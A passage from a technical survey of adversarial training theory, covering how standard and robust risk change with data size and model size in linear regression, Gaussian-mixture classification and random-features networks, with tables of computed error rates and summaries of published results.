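As in the single-input regressions described earlier, the standard risk can rise with more data even without a complete collapse. At ε = 0.8, below the limit of 0.89, the risk is about 1.52 at δ = 2 and 1.77 with unlimited data. The harm sets in gradually because regression coefficients shrink gradually, unlike the all-or-nothing weights in the classification problem.

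### Adversarial training as shrinkage that does not fade

The lasso is similar to ridge regression but penalises the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues showed under what conditions adversarial training gives the same solution as ridge regression or the lasso.

Suppose all responses are positive, each input feature averages zero over the training set, and the fitted coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response. Every error yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ is then positive, so the mean absolute error is just the mean of the errors. Because the features average zero, this equals the mean response ȳ, whatever θ is. The training objective becomes

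mean squared error + (ε‖θ‖\* + ȳ)² − ȳ².

The penalty now depends only on ‖θ‖\*. The minimiser is therefore also a ridge solution for some penalty λ under an ℓ2 attack, and a lasso solution under an ℓ∞ attack. No simple formula links ε to λ. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that a similar equivalence holds approximately for inputs symmetric around zero, without the other conditions. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, they found that the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso followed almost the same paths as the regularisation changed.

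The two kinds of shrinkage should respond differently to more data. A statistician weakens the penalty as the sample grows, because there is less noise to suppress. In the Gaussian example, the budget that minimises standard risk falls roughly like 1/δ. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of the fitted values at the training inputs. The bound requires a budget above 3‖Xᵀw‖∞/‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of noise. With Gaussian noise, a budget proportional to √(log p / n) is enough. The bound grows with the budget, so the best guarantee comes from a budget that shrinks as n grows.

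A real adversary does not become weaker when the defender collects more data, so a training budget matched to the attack stays fixed. As the data grow, that budget becomes less useful as a regulariser but still biases the estimate. This explains why the gap changes sign, without any special interaction between data and the adversary. A ridge penalty held at a fixed strength relative to the average training loss would behave in much the same way.

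As a regulariser, adversarial training has one practical advantage over the lasso, which is that one can set its budget without knowing the noise level. Doubling the noise w doubles both the numerator and the denominator of 3‖Xᵀw‖∞/‖w‖₁, so the ratio stays the same, whereas the corresponding lasso penalty has to double. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on wheat data, predicting a trait from genetic markers. They set the budget using random noise in place of the unknown w, and the result was comparable to that of a lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation.

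### Without noise, a small budget costs nothing

The permanent gap depends on noise in the responses. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, measured the risk against the noiseless value ⟨x, θ₀⟩ instead. For standard normal inputs and an ℓ2 attack, their results give two fixed thresholds:

- Up to ε = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the true vector θ₀ minimises both the standard and the adversarial risk.
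- From ε = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, the zero vector minimises the adversarial risk.

Between these budgets, the best vector is a partly shrunken copy of θ₀. The larger budget is the collapse budget above with σ = 0.

Noise removes the safe range below 0.80. An attack increases the loss by an amount that includes a term proportional to the length of θ times the mean absolute error. Without noise, the mean absolute error at θ₀ is zero, so shortening θ₀ can't reduce this term and only introduces errors. With noise, the error at θ₀ is positive, so a slight shortening reduces the term in proportion to the shortening, while the added squared error grows only with its square. Some shrinkage therefore lowers the adversarial loss at any positive budget. Real responses almost always contain noise, and adversarial training uses only those responses, so the model of Javanmard and colleagues better describes what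 it does.

Scetbon and Dohmatob also extended the analysis to any attack norm and to correlated inputs. The adversarial risk keeps the same form, with the dual norm ‖θ‖\* in place of the length. Because this risk is awkward to minimise, they proposed a simpler substitute,

(D + ε‖θ‖\*)²,

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the predictions of θ and θ₀. The substitute is never below the true adversarial risk and never more than 1.1124 times as large.

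The case ε = 1 with standard normal inputs and an ℓ2 attack attains this factor. The substitute then has the same value everywhere from zero to θ₀, although the true adversarial risk is about 10% lower at θ₀/2 than at θ₀. Scetbon and Dohmatob proposed estimating θ₀ and the input correlations first, then minimising the substitute. With enough data, the resulting adversarial risk comes within the same factor of the optimum. Their method separates learning the signal from making the model robust, whereas adversarial training does both with a single budget.

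### How general the trade-off is

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derived a lower bound on the sum of the two risks that does not require Gaussian inputs. It formalises the idea that robustness costs accuracy if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply under small perturbations. For a linear model with squared loss, in the units used here, the bound is

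standard risk + adversarial risk ≥ ⅓ · max{ε²‖θ‖\*²/p, 2σ²}.

In the worked example, this gives a lower bound of 0.67, whereas the smallest sum any linear model can achieve is 2.88. At ε = 0.5, the noise term is the larger of the two for every vector no longer than θ₀, so the attack does not affect the bound. The bound is informative only when ε‖θ‖\* is large compared with the noise.

Bahmani nevertheless warned against generalising from exactly solvable models, most of which have a linear or similarly simple predictor that is close to optimal. In regression on powers of a linear function, Bahmani's analysis suggests that robustness deteriorates as the degree rises. The constants found here, such as the sign change at 4.5 examples per dimension, are specific to the Gaussian linear model with equal noise and signal. The argument that a fixed budget leaves a bias while its reduction in variance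 fades is more general. It requires only that the population robust minimiser differ from the most accurate model.

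## What changes in classification?

In linear regression, test error peaks because the weight vector θ becomes too long. Doubling θ in a linear classifier changes none of its predictions, and in the classification problems of this section the error rate has no such peak. With two Gaussian classes and an ℓ2 budget below half the distance between their centres, more data lowers both the standard and the adversarial error rate. The test loss, which depends on the length of θ, still peaks.

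### Two Gaussian classes

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, by Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, analyses a mixture of two Gaussian classes in the proportional limit. An input with label y is yμ plus independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, where μ is now a vector of p numbers. Its length ‖μ‖ is half the distance between the class centres and stays fixed as p grows. The analysis covers attacks in any norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. It allows convex, decreasing losses such as the logistic, exponential and hinge losses, whereas Chen and colleagues used a linear loss.

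Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between θ and μ. The two accuracies of a linear classifier are then

standard accuracy = Φ(ρ‖μ‖),

adversarial accuracy = Φ(ρ‖μ‖ − ε‖θ‖\*/‖θ‖).

Under an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm ‖θ‖\* equals ‖θ‖, so the second formula becomes Φ(ρ‖μ‖ − ε). A linear classifier with a higher ρ is then more accurate both with and without the attack, so there is no trade-off between standard and adversarial accuracy, unlike in regression.

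### The threshold for robust separability

Training behaves differently depending on whether the data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels every training point correctly under every allowed perturbation. An ℓ2 attack can move each training point anywhere within a ball of radius ε, so the data are robustly separable if some hyperplane through the origin has every ball entirely on the side that matches its label.

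Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi proved that this property disappears abruptly. Below a sampling ratio δ\*, the data are robustly separable with probability approaching 1, and above it with probability approaching 0. For an ℓ2 attack, their formula can be written in terms of the cosine ρ as

δ\* = max over ρ of (1 − ρ²) / E[(ε − ρ‖μ‖ + g)₊²],

where g is a standard normal variable and (a)₊ is a if a is positive and zero otherwise.

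If a direction is chosen without looking at the individual training points, an example falls short of the required distance ε from the boundary by (ε − ρ‖μ‖ + g)₊. The learner can reduce these shortfalls by adjusting the part of θ perpendicular to μ. The convex Gaussian minimax theorem shows that this adjustment can eliminate a total squared shortfall of about (1 − ρ²)p. The total over n examples is n times the average squared shortfall, so separation is possible when n/p is below the ratio in the formula for some ρ.

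| Budget ε | Threshold δ\* for ‖μ‖ = 1 | Threshold δ\* for ‖μ‖ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.70 | 20.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

With 1000 dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 1, a linear classifier can fit about 3700 examples perfectly without an attack, but only about 1510 if it must still classify each one correctly under an attack of size 0.5.

At a fixed budget, the formula gives a higher threshold as the length of the class mean, ‖μ‖, increases, because classes further apart are easier to separate (see the table). The paper suggests that the threshold should fall instead. If the budget grows in proportion to ‖μ‖, whether the threshold rises or falls depends on their ratio. Doubling both raises the threshold from 1.51 to 2.1 when the budget is half of ‖μ‖, but lowers it from 0.72 to 0.43 when the two are equal.

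For other norms, the numerator involves the spherical width of a set, which measures how far the set extends in a random direction on average. The set contains the adjustments perpendicular to μ that keep the dual norm of θ at or below 1/ε. A larger budget shrinks this set and so lowers the threshold. (The general theorem prints a minimum where its own worked examples correctly take a maximum. The minimum would always be zero.)

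### Accuracy on either side of the threshold

Below the threshold, many vectors reach zero training loss, at least in the limit of infinite length. For losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, gradient descent converges in direction to the robust maximum-margin classifier, the shortest θ for which

yᵢ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩ − ε‖θ‖\* ≥ 1 for every training example.

The hinge loss gives the same classifier with a vanishingly small ridge penalty. Without the penalty, gradient descent stops once every worst-case margin reaches 1, and classifiers pointing in other directions can also meet that condition.

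Under an ℓ2 attack, the direction of this classifier does not depend on ε. The attack moves every training point the same distance towards the boundary, so the direction with the largest margin before the attack also has the largest margin after it. Adversarial training therefore does not change either accuracy while the data remain robustly separable. The largest margin M is the budget at which δ\* would equal the actual sampling ratio. The maximising ρ in the formula for δ\* gives the classifier's cosine.

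Above the threshold, no vector fits every attacked example, and the loss has a finite minimiser. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi characterise it through a convex-concave problem in three scalars for an ℓ2 attack and six for most other norms. With the hinge loss and an ℓ2 attack, the optimality conditions reduce to three equations in ρ and two auxiliary numbers, s and k:

‖μ‖ · E[T] = ρ/δ,

E[T²] = (1 − ρ²)/δ,

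P(0 < s + g < k) = (1 − ερ/‖μ‖)/δ.

T is s + g, clipped to [0, k]. It represents how much training has raised an example's margin relative to a fresh example's, divided by the length of θ. The budget appears only in the third equation. The length of θ, 1/(s + ρ‖μ‖ − ε), grows without bound as δ falls towards the threshold.

### Both error rates fall with more data

The next table gives the error rates that follow from these equations for ‖μ‖ = 1 and a test budget of 0.5. The last two columns are for an averaging classifier, which uses the average of yᵢxᵢ as its weight vector.

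| Examples per dimension, δ | Ordinary training: standard error | Ordinary training: adversarial error | Training at ε = 0.5: standard error | Training at ε = 0.5: adversarial error | Averaging: standard error | Averaging: adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.0% | 51.3% | 32.0% | 51.3% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 48.8% | 29.8% | 48.8% | 24.0% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 42.4% | 20.7% | 37.6% |
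| 4 | 25.2% | 43.3% | 20.1% | 36.8% | 18.6% | 34.7% |
| 10 | 19.1% | 35.4% | 17.6% | 33.3% | 17.0% | 32.5% |
| unlimited | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.9% | 30.9% |

The values in every column decrease from top to bottom, so more data doesn't increase either error. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found the same in their plots for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and noted that they did not see the double descent found in other models.

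The curves change slope at the separability threshold. With ordinary training, the standard error falls by less than 3 percentage points between δ = 1 and the threshold at δ = 3.70, where it is 27.0%, and then by almost 2 more points by δ = 4. Below the threshold, the classifier depends entirely on the training points closest to the boundary, which are the least typical of their class, while above it more examples influence the result.

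The robust-standard gap, measured in error rates, is never positive here. It is zero up to δ = 1.51, where adversarial training at ε = 0.5 leaves the separable regime. It reaches about −5 percentage points at δ = 4, then rises to −1.5 at δ = 10 and to zero with unlimited data, because the error of ordinary training falls towards that of adversarial training.

An ℓ∞ attack can leave a positive gap. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, by Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, plots results for the hinge loss with a small ridge penalty and a budget of ε/√p per coordinate. Both errors again fall as δ grows, with a second sharp drop just after the separability threshold. With very little data, the training budget hardly affects the standard error. Adversarial training lowers the standard error when there is more data, but raises it when there is a great deal.

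The final gap can be calculated for the class means in these plots, whose coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 1/p. With unlimited data, adversarial training moves every coordinate of μ towards zero by the budget, and sets those smaller than the budget in absolute value to zero. At ε = 0.5, this raises the standard error from 15.9% to 17.0% and lowers the adversarial error from 27.4% to 25.9%. More data therefore eventually widens the gap in standard error between the two models, to about 1 percentage point, although both keep improving.

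### The peak remains in the test loss

The length of θ affects the loss but not the error rates. The next table gives the average hinge loss on unperturbed test data for the same ℓ2 example. Below the threshold, the values are for the shortest θ with zero training loss.

| Examples per dimension, δ | Ordinary training: hinge loss | Training at ε = 0.5: hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
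| 1 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 1.51 | finite | infinite |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3.70 | infinite | finite |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| unlimited | 0.38 | 0.40 |

A vector of zeros has a loss of 1, so both columns show sample-wise double descent. The peak lies exactly at the separability threshold, where only an extremely long vector can give every training example a worst-case margin of 1. Because the vector is so long, any mistake it makes on new data produces a very large loss. As in regression, a larger budget moves the peak to smaller sample sizes.

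Going from 0.5 to 1 example per dimension at ε = 0.5 raises the test loss by more than 40% but lowers the error rate by about 2 percentage points. Someone who looks only at the loss could conclude that more data hurts, even though the classifier makes fewer errors.

### Attacks stronger than the class mean

More data can still raise the standard error rate when ε exceeds ‖μ‖. Near θ = 0, every smooth decreasing loss is almost linear in the margin, so a small step from zero lowers the training loss only if the average of yᵢxᵢ is longer than ε. Under an ℓ2 attack, training therefore returns θ = 0 once

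ε ≥ √(‖μ‖² + 1/δ).

The 1/δ term comes from noise in the average and shrinks with more data. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 1.2, the model collapses at about 2.3 examples per dimension. Just before that, its standard error is 20.2% and its adversarial error is 64.3%. Afterwards its output favors neither label, and if it gives every input the same label, both errors are 50%. The extra data makes the standard error much worse but improves the adversarial error, as in the earlier examples with strong adversaries.

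The change is sudden because θ shrinks steadily towards zero while its direction remains useful. Just before the collapse, the classifier still has 20.2% standard error, and rescaling θ would preserve it. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi ended their curves at the collapse because a zero vector has no defined accuracy.

### Labels that depend on the input

In a Gaussian mixture, the label is drawn first and determines where the input is likely to fall. Taheri and colleagues also analysed models in which the input x is drawn first, from a single Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and the label then depends on ⟨x, θ₀⟩ for a true vector θ₀ of length 1. In the logistic version, the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−⟨x, θ₀⟩)). In the sign version, it is the sign of ⟨x, θ₀⟩. Their theorems also allow a ridge penalty, different budgets in training and testing, and correlated inputs.

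They plotted the sign version for the hinge loss in 200 dimensions. Standard and adversarial error both fell with more data under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but at a fixed sampling ratio, adversarial training barely reduced the adversarial error. One reason is that many inputs lie close to the true boundary. Even θ₀, which has zero standard error, has an adversarial error of P(|g| < 0.5), or 38%, under an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5.

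These attacks succeed by moving an input to a point where its true label changes. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) considers consistent perturbations, which leave the true label unchanged. It also works in the proportional limit, with separate budgets for training and testing.

For these models, Taheri and colleagues conjectured that the data also stop being robustly separable above a certain number of examples per dimension, and that this threshold falls as the attack budget grows. Without an attack, sign labels are always linearly separable because θ₀ classifies every example correctly. Repeating the mixture calculation for an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5 suggests a threshold of about 1.8 examples per dimension.

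The proofs assume Gaussian inputs, but Taheri and colleagues also simulated a mixture in which the noise in each coordinate was +1 or −1. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1 in both training and testing, the errors matched the Gaussian formulas closely.

### Which training budget is best?

For an ℓ2 attack on the mixture, one training budget is best for every test budget, because the adversarial error depends on the trained model only through ρ. In Taheri and colleagues' plots, a larger training budget always lowered both errors, up to the budget at which the model collapses. Just below that budget, θ is so short that nearly every margin is less than 1, where the hinge loss is linear. Every example then has equal influence, and the trained vector points along the average of yᵢxᵢ.

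For the mixture, the best ℓ2 adversarial training therefore reproduces the averaging classifier. At δ = 2 and a test budget of 0.5, training with a budget of 0.5 gives an adversarial error of 42.4%, while training with a budget just under 1.22 gives 37.6%. Averaging also gives 37.6%, without any adversarial training. Linear discriminant analysis reduces to averaging here, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi likewise found that it had the better adversarial accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. The large budget helps in this example because training then uses all the data more evenly, which has little to do with the attack.

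Under an ℓ∞ attack, the best training budget is finite. In Taheri and colleagues' plots for test budgets of 0.5 and 0.9, it was typically larger than the test budget and fell as the amount of data grew. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi saw the same decline at a test budget of 0.3, though they describe the attack as ℓ∞ in the text and ℓ1 in the figure's caption. With unlimited data, the training budget that minimizes adversarial error equals the test budget.

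Some ℓ∞ adversarial training improves accuracy at moderate δ even when the test data are not attacked. In the curves of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, standard accuracy first declines as the training budget grows, while the data are still robustly separable, then rises to a maximum and falls again. Adversarial training therefore helps only when the budget is large enough to make the data non-separable, and the best budget again decreases as δ grows.

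### The best trade-off at a fixed amount of data

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi left open what the best possible trade-off between standard and adversarial accuracy is at a fixed sampling ratio, and whether some form of adversarial training achieves it for every attack strength.

Bahmani later proved that a classifier's standard and adversarial errors add up to at least the probability that an input lies within ε of its decision boundary. For the best classifier in the ℓ2 example, this gives a lower bound of 0.24, while the errors add up to 0.47. The bound does not involve the number of training examples, so it does not settle the first question.

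In the mixture, the average of yᵢxᵢ contains all the training set's information about μ. If nothing is known in advance about the direction of μ, no linear classifier can be expected to achieve a higher ρ than this average. Under an ℓ2 attack, averaging therefore minimises both errors for every test budget.

The ℓ∞ case can also be solved for the normally distributed class means used in the plots. Given the training data, the best estimate of μ is the average of yᵢxᵢ multiplied by δ/(1 + δ). In high dimension, the accuracy of any linear classifier is almost the same whether computed with μ or this estimate, so the learner can optimise the trade-off directly. The solution is soft thresholding, which moves each coordinate of the estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Varying this amount from zero to the attack's budget per coordinate traces the best trade-off curve.

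At δ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the trade-off curve runs from a standard error of 20.7% and an adversarial error of 33.8% to 22.4% and 31.8%, respectively. With unlimited data, it runs from 15.9% and 27.4% to 17.0% and 25.9%. Both errors are lower at each endpoint, so more data improves the best available trade-off.

The solution also suggests why the best training budget exceeds the test budget when data are limited. Thresholding the estimate at the attack's budget is the same as thresholding the raw average at 1 + 1/δ times that budget, which is 1.5 times at δ = 2 and 1.1 times at δ = 10. The higher threshold compensates for noise in the average.

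This method attains the best trade-off for every ℓ∞ budget, but it requires knowing how the coordinates of μ are distributed. It also estimates μ first and accounts for the attack afterwards, so its performance does not show that adversarial training itself can reach the same trade-off.

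## Does a larger model help or hurt?

The linear models of the last sections have one parameter per input dimension, so enlarging them requires changing the data. In the random-features model, the number of parameters can change while the input dimension stays fixed. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second layer. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, by Hassani and Javanmard, computes this network's adversarial risk exactly. If the training set stays the same size, a large enough adversarially trained model predicts almost zero for every new input, however small the budget. With ordinary training, the same network often works best at infinite size.

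### The model and the attack

The data are those of the regression sections, rescaled so that the true vector, now called β, has length 1 and the noise has variance σ². The model combines N features:

f(x) = Σ θₗ · [max(⟨wₗ, x⟩, 0) − 1/√(2π)].

The wₗ are random vectors of length 1, and the constant makes each feature average zero. Adversarial training fits the N weights θₗ, again with squared loss and an ℓ2 budget ε. In the proportional limit, the number of features per dimension, N/p, and the number of examples per dimension, δ = n/p, stay fixed. Their ratio, N/n, measures overparametrisation.

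Because the target is linear, the nonlinear part of the features cannot help predict it. The results are therefore weak evidence about problems where a network needs its nonlinearity.

### Replacing the features under attack

The proof replaces the features with simpler ones that have the same means and nearly the same correlations. Each feature becomes

½⟨wₗ, x⟩ + 0.30uₗ,

where the uₗ are independent standard normal variables. This is the noisy linear model. Write b = ½ Σ θₗwₗ for the linear function that the network computes on average. Then

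standard risk = σ² + ‖b − β‖² + 0.091‖θ‖².

The replacement would give the wrong answer if one made it before working out the attack. In the noisy linear model, moving x leaves every uₗ unchanged, so the adversary could exploit only b. In the real network, each feature is active on about half of all inputs and contributes a slope of θₗwₗ when it is. The slope at a given input is the sum over the active features. It averages b, and the random pattern of active features adds a further ¼‖θ‖² to its squared length. The typical slope K therefore satisfies

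K² = ‖b‖² + 0.25‖θ‖²,

and the adversarial risk is

standard risk + ε²K² + 2√(2/π) · εK · √(standard risk).

This is the formula for linear regression with K in place of the length of θ̂.

To justify this, Hassani and Javanmard had to prove, among other things, that the attack switches few features on or off, so that the slope at the original input determines the damage. An attack of length ε can shift an individual ⟨wₗ, x⟩ by up to ε, but the sum of the squared shifts stays bounded as N grows, so nearly all the shifts are tiny. They also had to prove that the slope has almost the same length at nearly every training example, whatever the weights.

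The third step is the replacement. A central limit theorem would justify it for weights chosen in advance, but the trained weights depend on the training data. Hassani and Javanmard compared the minimum training loss under the two kinds of features. They added small penalties to the loss so that they could recover the trained model's risk from it. An earlier proof of this kind needed a smooth, odd activation function and had no attack term, so they adapted it. They also showed that no single weight is large enough to dominate the sum.

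After these steps, the convex Gaussian minimax theorem reduces training to a problem in five scalars. The error bound in the first step shrinks only as log(p)/p^(1/6), which is still above 2 at p = 1000, so the theory alone doesn't guarantee accuracy at ordinary sizes. In simulations with p = 100, n = 300 and σ² = 0.5, however, gradient descent closely matched the predicted curves.

### Adversarial risk against model size

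The table uses the same sampling ratio (δ = 3) and noise level (σ² = 0.5) as those simulations. The values come from solving the limiting equations numerically. The last two columns use the same budget in training and testing. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.50.

| Features per example, N/n | Ordinary training: standard risk | Budget just above zero: standard risk | ε = 0.5: adversarial risk | ε = 1: adversarial risk |
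|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 2.03 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 2.55 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 2.15 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| unlimited | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Ordinary training shows model-wise double descent. As the model grows, the risk falls slightly, rises to a peak at N = n, where the model can first fit its training data exactly, and falls from there on. With a tiny budget, the risk also falls after the peak, but it starts rising again somewhere beyond N = 4n.

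At ε = 1, models with fewer than about 0.52 features per example return θ = 0. Larger models do worse under attack than predicting zero, and the risk peaks at about 3.0 when N is between four and five times n. At ε = 0.5, the peak is near N = 2n. Hassani and Javanmard likewise found that the peak moves towards larger models as the budget grows, and that for ε of 1 or more the risk never drops below that of predicting zero. With noise of σ² = 0.5, they found a minimum in the overparametrised range only for budgets up to 0.05, compared with 0.5 without noise.

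In the talk *Overparametrization and Robustness*, Hassani (2022) said that the best model is infinitely large when there is no adversary and has no features at the other extreme, ε = 1.

With more data per dimension, increasing the model size starts to hurt earlier. Hassani and Javanmard reported one setting, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 100 or 1000, in which the risk rises with N/n over the whole plotted range. That range omits the smallest models, for which adding features must at first lower the risk. At δ = 1000, a model with N = 0.01n already has ten features per dimension. With unlimited data, ordinary training would give a model of that size a standard risk only 0.04 above the noise level, so adding more features can help little.

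### Why the larger model ignores the signal

A very large random-features model can fit a training response in two ways. It can use the linear function b, which carries over to new inputs, or it can use the nonlinear part of its features, which behaves like a fresh random number at each example and so can only memorise. Suppose b leaves an error ρᵢ on example i, and the nonlinear part fits that error exactly. When N is much larger than n and p, the weights then have

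‖θ‖² ≈ (4p/N)‖b‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ² / (0.091N).

Ordinary training picks the shortest θ that fits the data. After the objective is multiplied by 0.091N, this is the same as minimising Σᵢ ρᵢ² + 0.36p‖b‖², which is ridge regression with a penalty of 0.36p. The best penalty in the example is 0.5p, so the infinitely large model has a nearly optimal penalty, and its standard risk of 0.69 matches that of tuned ridge regression to two decimals.

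With a small budget, adversarial training also fits the data exactly, but it picks the fit with the smallest slope K. Substituting ‖θ‖² into the formula for K² gives ridge regression again, now with a penalty of

0.36(N + p).

The penalty grows as the model gets larger. A linear function b has a slope of at least ‖b‖ however many features produce it, but memorising requires less slope as features are added. Training therefore relies more on memorising and shrinks b towards zero.

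The same happens at any positive budget in the limit of large N. The training loss is never below ε²K², and fitting the data exactly by memorising it can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero as N grows. The trained model's slope must therefore shrink to zero, and so must its predictions on new inputs. Hassani and Javanmard used a budget near zero to represent ordinary training, but when N exceeds n the two methods produce different exact fits, and the difference grows with N.

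At moderate sizes, the added features make the model more sensitive. At ε = 1, going from N = n to N = 4n lowers the standard risk from 1.24 to 1.11 but raises the typical slope from 0.27 to 0.77. By N = 10n, the slope has fallen to 0.60.

This harm comes entirely from limited data. With unlimited data, an extra feature can never raise the lowest achievable adversarial risk, because training can give it zero weight. At ε = 0.5, a large model with far more examples than features would approach a risk of 1.14. The table's rows don't show the effect of collecting more data for a fixed model, because that changes both N/n and δ.

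### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. For inputs of length about 1 and a model with N parameters, fitting the training data to a fixed amount below the noise level requires, up to logarithmic factors,

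L ≥ constant · √(np/N).

Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but keeping L bounded takes about np.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before seeing the data. In high dimension, such a function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, a property called isoperimetry. It therefore matches n noisy labels with probability only about exp(−np/L²). A model with N parameters of moderate size contains roughly exp(N) noticeably different functions, so N must be at least about np/L² for there to be a reasonable chance that one of them fits the labels.

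The theorem holds for almost any model, including deep networks, provided the weights are not extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke showed that this condition is necessary for networks with three layers but left the two-layer case open. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses that case. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to other data, such as dependent examples, and states a version with explicit constants. That version requires about 3 million examples for a fit 0.1 below the noise level and 99% confidence.

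The random-features results agree with this law. Inputs there have length about √p, so in those units the bound on the slope becomes a constant times √(n/N). In the example above, the memorising fit has a slope of about 2√(n/N) when N is large, which matches the law's rate, at least at typical inputs. The larger model is a smoother fit to its training data, but only because it predicts close to zero everywhere else.

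A small Lipschitz constant on its own therefore doesn't imply a low adversarial risk. A low risk doesn't require fitting the noise either. The linear function β has a slope of 1 and doesn't fit the noise, so the law sets no minimum size for a model that computes it. Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust test error an open problem.

The law also gives only a necessary condition. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) studied how models with ordinary training respond to attacks whose length is a fixed fraction of the input's length. These attacks are much stronger than those with a constant budget, since the inputs have length √p. For random features models with common activation functions, they proved that the output's sensitivity to such attacks grows at least like n^(1/6), however many features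 the model has, as long as n is well below p^(3/2).

The result is different for the neural tangent kernel model, which approximates a network by its first-order change around its random starting weights. With an even activation function (one that gives the same output for z and −z), the model's sensitivity matches the law's lower bound. Its features are also fixed, so fixed features alone do not prevent a smooth fit.

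### Wider networks in practice

Practitioners who train image networks adversarially usually find that larger networks are more robust. Bubeck and Sellke made what they called a highly speculative comparison between their law and the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on handwritten digits. In those experiments, robust accuracy became high at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law suggested 1 to 10 million, if one guesses that the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150.

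A prediction is robust if it is correct and no allowed perturbation changes it. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that wider networks were correct more often on small colour images, but that attacks also changed their predictions more often. When the strength of the robustness term in the loss was held fixed, a network widened by a factor of five was slightly more robust than one widened by a factor of ten. A stronger term let the wider networks benefit from their size. Comparisons that keep a setting tuned on a small network can therefore understate how robust a large one can be.

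### Networks that learn their features

In the random-features model, the first layer cannot adapt to the target. A network that learns its first layer could represent the same linear target with two features, because

max(⟨β, x⟩, 0) − max(−⟨β, x⟩, 0) = ⟨β, x⟩.

Its slope would be exactly β, with no excess from features that point in irrelevant directions.

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, proved a general version of this idea. They assumed that the expected response depends on only k directions of the input, and that the input's components along those directions are independent of the rest. Under an ℓ2 attack, some optimal robust predictor uses only those k directions, because any predictor can be averaged over the irrelevant components. The full adversary does no more damage to the averaged predictor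 than an adversary that moves the input only along the relevant directions does to the original.

This suggests training the first layer ordinarily and then training the second layer adversarially. When the response is a polynomial in a single direction of the input, finding that direction takes a number of examples roughly proportional to p. Once the first layer has learned the relevant directions, the number of features and further examples needed doesn't depend on p. Robust learning therefore needs little more data than ordinary learning.

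The guarantee holds for every network above a minimum width, so extra features do no harm. But the method also limits the length of the second-layer weights to a constant divided by √N, and the random-features analysis has no such limit. Because the limit restricts memorising, some of the difference between the two results may come from it rather than from the learned features.

In simulations with 100 features, 100 dimensions and a budget of 1, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues compared adversarial training of both layers from a random start with training that began from the correct direction. Starting from the correct direction gave a considerably lower adversarial test error. Each step used fresh examples, so memorising cannot explain the gap. The more likely cause is that adversarial training from a random start is poor at finding the correct direction.

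Adversarially trained neural networks can also fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well under attack, as *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2024) shows under an assumption about the data distribution. The length of training also affects robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts two results for networks that stay close to their starting weights. The earlier result is that adversarial training can reach the best robust weights nearby if it runs for a suitable time. The other, by Fu and Wang (2025), is that prolonged adversarial training eventually makes such networks less robust.

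## Does it help to stop before fitting the training data perfectly?

A penalty or early stopping can make a model more robust even when the training labels contain no noise. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues proved this for linear regression in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), and found the same effect in logistic regression. The result is relevant to data size because several of the error peaks in earlier sections occur where a model can only just fit its training data. If a penalty removes such a peak, the extra data hurt only because the model was trained without one.

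### Linear regression without noise

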